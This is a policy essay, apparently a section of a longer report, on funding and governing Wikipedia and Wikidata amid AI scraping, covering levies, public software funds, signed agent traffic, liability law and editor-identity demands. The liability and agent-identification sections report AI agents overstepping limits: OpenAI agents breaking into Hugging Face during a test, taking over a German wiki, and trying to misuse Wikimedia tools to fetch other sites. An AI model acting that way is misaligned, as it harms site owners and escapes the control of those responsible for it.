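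These arguments are mainly about training, which draws on far more pages than retrieval does, but retrieval is also hard to license. In Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit of four chatbots, the 25 most cited domains received less than a quarter of the citations, so deals with all 25 would leave more than three quarters of the citations uncovered. A standard licence that any site could post on its pages, as Wikipedia does, looks more practical than thousands of contracts.

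### A levy on heavy users, with a cap on each one

The second proposal starts from the view that AI companies owe the reference commons something even when they break no law. Pranay Khattar and Vasilis Kostakis of Tallinn University of Technology, in *Mining the commons*, call for a settlement in which each party takes on long-term obligations:

- AI companies would pay through contracts and a "commons levy" based on how much they use.
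- Governments and international bodies would recognise Wikipedia as digital public infrastructure, which would let them help to finance it.
- Charitable funders would pay for the permanent running costs of the organisations that maintain such projects, instead of one-off projects.
- The Foundation would limit the share of its budget that any one company or industry may supply, and volunteers would have meaningful oversight of the terms.

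Their cautionary example is OpenSSL, software that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. It received about $2,000 a year in donations when researchers found a serious flaw, Heartbleed, in 2014. Emergency funding followed but later stopped. Wikidata's query service has a similar weakness because it depends on Blazegraph, database software that is no longer maintained.

Unlike OpenSSL's maintainers, who had almost no money, the Foundation spends $191 million a year and still took eight years to choose a replacement for Blazegraph. More income alone would probably not have prevented the May outage. Income reserved for Wikidata's upkeep might have, but the reconciliation service that failed that spring needed a clear owner as much as money.

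It is also unclear whether the levy would be a price that companies agree to in a contract, like the one Wikimedia Enterprise already charges, or a tax imposed by a legislature. A tax would pass through a treasury, and somebody would have to decide how much of it goes to Wikipedia rather than to OpenStreetMap or free software.

The size of the levy depends on what it is meant to cover. The Foundation has paid roughly $3 million a year for internet hosting. Bots produce about 65% of its most expensive traffic, so a levy that recovered their share of that bill would raise about $2 million, a quarter of what Enterprise already earns. Including the cost of the engineers who fight scrapers would raise the figure, but a levy large enough to change the Foundation's finances would have to reflect what the content is worth to AI companies. Nobody has a good way to measure that, and the companies would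 dispute any estimate.

If the Foundation depended on AI companies for money, it might become reluctant to cross them. Khattar and Kostakis warn that Wikipedia could end up as "a thin nonprofit shell for others' AI roadmaps", and they propose capping any one client's share of the Foundation's revenue. A 5% cap, for example, would be about $10.4 million, more than all of Enterprise's customers together paid in 2024–25. Adopting the cap now would cost the Foundation nothing, but it would be much harder once a company was paying more than that.

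Google had already been a paying customer of the Foundation for three years by November 2025, when Jimmy Wales made an appeal. The Foundation therefore did not begin to pursue paid access only after the bandwidth crisis and that appeal, as they claim. Public pressure may have influenced the deals less than a supporter of the levy would hope.

### Public money for shared software

Two European schemes come closest to the public financing that Khattar and Kostakis want. One is Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which began in 2022 as the Sovereign Tech Fund and pays developers to maintain open software that many others depend on. By late 2024 it had spent a little over €23 million on about 60 projects, an average of about €390,000 each, which is enough to employ a few engineers for a year.

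The newer scheme is an EU consortium for digital commons, founded by France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands. It started work in December 2025, has its seat in Paris, and mainly helps projects find funding, legal advice and technical support. NGI Commons' *Digital Commons Policy Summit 2026* (2026) describes a meeting in Brussels on 16 November that more than 100 people attended in person. According to its headline, the EU "NOW has everything it needs" to put open source at the centre of its policy. But the consortium is still young, and having the institutions does not guarantee a budget.

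Neither scheme appears to have funded Wikidata so far. Wikidata looks like a reasonable candidate for the German agency, which has paid for work on the software behind OpenStreetMap, another reference project. Wikimedia Deutschland develops Wikidata's software in Berlin, and QLever, the database that the Foundation's engineers want to use instead of Blazegraph, comes from the University of Freiburg. A grant of the usual size could pay for adapting the tools that the switch will break, which the Foundation has asked users to list.

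Public money is unreliable, however. In 2024 a draft EU research programme left out the Next Generation Internet initiative, which had supported hundreds of small open-source projects, and their developers had to campaign to restore it. A government that pays for an encyclopedia might also expect to influence it. The German model partly answers that objection, because the agency commissions software repairs and has no say in what anyone writes with the software. But paying patrollers or editors from a ministry's budget would give critics of Wikipedia's neutrality a new argument.

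### Agents that a website can recognise

After the OpenAI investigation, the Foundation demanded that website owners be able to identify agents and decide how to treat them, a more modest proposal than a levy. It also told The Record's Greig that AI companies "are not doing enough to secure their systems" and argued that smaller organisations end up carrying the burden.

Any scraper can copy another program's user-agent label, but a digital signature is harder to fake. An AI company sends all its agents' requests through a gateway, which signs each one with a secret key. The website checks the signature against a public key the company has published. It can then limit that company to a set rate, such as ten queries a minute, or block it. OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests this way in 2025.

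Signatures would have helped in the May outage only if the scraper belonged to a company that signs its requests, which nobody has established. In that case, engineers could have added up the load by company and found the scraper on the first day instead of the last. The agents that the Foundation traced to OpenAI had tried to use Wikimedia's note-taking and citation tools to fetch pages from other websites. If they had succeeded, those websites would have received unsigned requests from Wikimedia.

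Signatures identify the gateway's operator, which may not be an AI company. Bryan Jacobs ran TomWikiAssist, the agent that Wikipedia's editors blocked in March, and Gizmodo reports that he objected when they tried to find out who was operating it. If he had run it from his own computer, a rule for AI companies would not have covered it.

The strongest argument against the duty is that it burdens those who obey it. Wikimedia blocked an updater that the company Geneea had clearly labelled. The duty would have made Geneea easier to find but no better treated. Scrapers that pose as readers would stay hidden, and the Foundation can stop only about 30% of abusive requests, according to *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet*. Websites therefore need to offer something in return, such as higher limits for signed traffic, because otherwise a sensible company would keep its agents anonymous.

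### Liability, and what senators heard

A website owner who identifies the agent that caused damage still has to get someone to pay for it. Senators discussed this problem at a hearing on "rogue" AI agents on 30 September 2026. The main example was a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Chris Painter, the president of the evaluator METR, testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test and that some 700 of them took part in the break-in (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

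Josh Hawley, the Republican who chaired the hearing, summed up his position as "if you break it, you pay for it". Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that his bill would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and would make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to both. Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced the bill with him, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026). Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress to go further and consider strict liability where agents cause injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm whether or not it was careless. Ohm also pointed out that hacking laws often require proof of intent, which is a difficult requirement to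 apply when a program does the hacking.

These plans would have done little for Wikimedia. Sending too many queries to a public service isn't obviously hacking. The Foundation says only that OpenAI's traffic "may have contributed" to the outage, and would have to prove how much the traffic contributed. Nobody buys the query service, so there were no lost sales to claim, and Ohm's strict liability presumably wouldn't cover a database of facts about people and places. Hawley's bill fits the failed attempts on the note-taking tool better. American computer-crime law already counts the cost of investigating an intrusion as a loss, and that cost was the real damage to the Foundation.

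Neither plan would help MacIsaac. Google's summary confused him with a sex offender, but no agent broke into anything, so he would have to rely on ordinary defamation law.

Several Republicans on the subcommittee objected that restrictions would help China. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," Joni Ernst said. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, gave a fair reply, that a government that controls its internet as tightly as China's is unlikely to let rogue agents run free. Liability would not require a pause, since a company would pay for any damage it caused and otherwise carry on as before. The White House chose a voluntary route instead. The day before the hearing, AI executives signed safety commitments that President Trump called "morally binding".

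The record on voluntary disclosure is poor. Fortune (2026) reported that a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki earlier in 2026, and that the company confirmed it only after Reuters published the story. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that many such incidents never become public. Requiring AI companies to notify the owner of any site their agents enter or alter would help the Foundation more than a right to sue, because its staff had to find the activity themselves, months later.

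### Saying which copy an answer came from

Companies could also disclose where their data comes from. Wikipedia and Wikidata number every saved version of a page, so a company that shows a fact from either could attach the version number and the time it made its copy. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, but readers can't use a summary for a whole model to trace a single fact, such as a date of death, to its source.

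When New York appeared under a false name in August 2018, Snapchat could have seen from the version number that its map supplier was using data from before the correction. For the claim that Altman had died, the number would have pointed to an edit that a volunteer reverted after 42 minutes, and any program could have looked up that revert. A bank that found "member of parliament" listed for the younger Ruth Calder could have checked in the same way whether the statement was still there.

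Such a label would mainly be for software, since few people would read it. Software can compare two version numbers in a fraction of a second, which makes this one of the cheapest proposals here. Companies might argue that the label reveals how their systems work, but Google could use it on its own panels without disclosing anything. The label wouldn't work for what a language model has learned in training, because the finished model keeps no record of its sources. It also wouldn't have helped with the Croatian articles, whose latest versions were the false ones.

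### Governments that ask for names

All of these proposals give outsiders more power over the projects, and recent events explain why that makes volunteers nervous. In April 2025 the chief federal prosecutor in Washington, Ed Martin, questioned the Foundation's tax-exempt status, which lets American donors deduct their gifts. In August a Republican-led committee of the House of Representatives opened an investigation and demanded that the Foundation identify certain editors and hand over any evidence of influence by foreign operatives or universities. *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet* reports that the Foundation answered both in 2025 and had no news of either by July 2026.

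An inquiry is expensive even if it comes to nothing. According to the same article, the Foundation nearly doubled its spending on lobbying to $174,300 in a year, then hired a law firm at $150,000 a quarter, which would be $600,000 over a full year. It has also expanded the team that protects volunteers. In June 2026 it joined a fan-fiction charity in a court brief against Texas's rules on age checks in app stores. *Amicus in 5th Circuit age verification/app store case* (Tushnet, 2026) presented the rules as a threat to noncommercial speech.

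Britain's Online Safety Act raised the question of whether Wikipedia's editors should identify themselves, though it wasn't aimed at Wikipedia. The Act requires the largest platforms, known as Category 1, to let users verify their identity and filter out unverified users. The size limits and features that define the category don't distinguish between a social network and an encyclopedia. The Wikimedia Foundation argued that a verified Wikipedia user might be able to stop unverified volunteers from changing what he had written. That power would have helped somebody like Kubura, who led the group that controlled Croatian Wikipedia.

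The Foundation and a volunteer challenged these rules in the High Court and lost in August 2025. But the judge said his decision did not give the government or Ofcom, the regulator, a "green light" to significantly impede Wikipedia. Ofcom had not yet decided which services belonged in the category, so the court was ruling on a harm that had not happened.

The EU's Digital Services Act is a milder form of control. The European Commission classed Wikipedia as a "very large online platform" in April 2023. The Foundation therefore has to assess each year whether its service creates serious risks, for example to elections. It also has to reduce any risks it finds and pay for an independent audit. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, which is about $12 million for the Foundation. These duties apply to the Foundation as host, and volunteers still decide what an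 article contains.

Elsewhere, governments have targeted the volunteers themselves. Belarus arrested the editor Mark Bernstein in March 2022, shortly after a pro-government channel published his personal details, and a court later sentenced him to three years of restricted freedom. Rights groups reported in 2023 that a Saudi court had increased the sentence of Osama Khalid, an administrator on Arabic Wikipedia, to 32 years, which later rulings reportedly shortened. Courts in democracies can also demand editors' details, as the Delhi High Court did in 2024 when it ordered the Foundation to disclose those of editors whom the news agency ANI accused of defaming it. The Foundation eventually agreed to hand them over under seal.

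These cases are the best argument against a register of editors, whoever keeps it, because the Foundation can't be forced to hand over names it has never collected.

### The case for outsiders

People who want more oversight raise a serious concern that, through search panels and chatbots, Wikipedia's content now reaches hundreds of millions of people who never agreed to its rules and can't see its editors' arguments. Fewer than 500 active accounts can determine what speakers of an entire language read on Wikipedia about a war crimes trial. Critics in the United States add that a tax exemption is a public subsidy, so the public may ask what it is subsidising. Senator Ted Cruz has expressed "alarm" at claims that editors coordinated to spread antisemitic narratives.

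Bernadette Meehan, the Foundation's chief executive, invites critics to become editors. This is good advice for someone who finds an error on a well-watched page. It was useless to Croatians whom administrators had blocked, and is not much more useful to the historians who complained that English Wikipedia's arbitrators punish rudeness more readily than distortion. It also asks the person who was harmed to make the correction.

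The Anti-Defamation League proposes verifying the identity of people who edit sensitive topics. In a narrower version, an outside service would confirm only that each account belongs to a different person, without telling the Wikimedia Foundation who that person is. This would stop one person from voting six times through separate accounts. But the service would still hold the names, and a court in Delhi or a committee in Washington could demand them from the service instead of the Foundation. A volunteer in Belarus would have to trust the service with his identity, which could put him in prison if it were disclosed.

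Outsiders can examine articles without knowing who wrote them. An expert did this for the Foundation's 2021 assessment of Croatian Wikipedia, with no power to edit the articles, but started only after volunteers had banned the ringleader. The Foundation could use the EU's yearly risk assessment as a timetable for commissioning reviews of small editions whose administrators nobody else can check.

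Reviewers would have their own biases, and no panel would satisfy everyone on Taiwan or Gaza. But anyone can read a published review and dispute it page by page, and volunteers from other editions could use it as grounds for a vote. Croatian editors spent years without such a review or vote.
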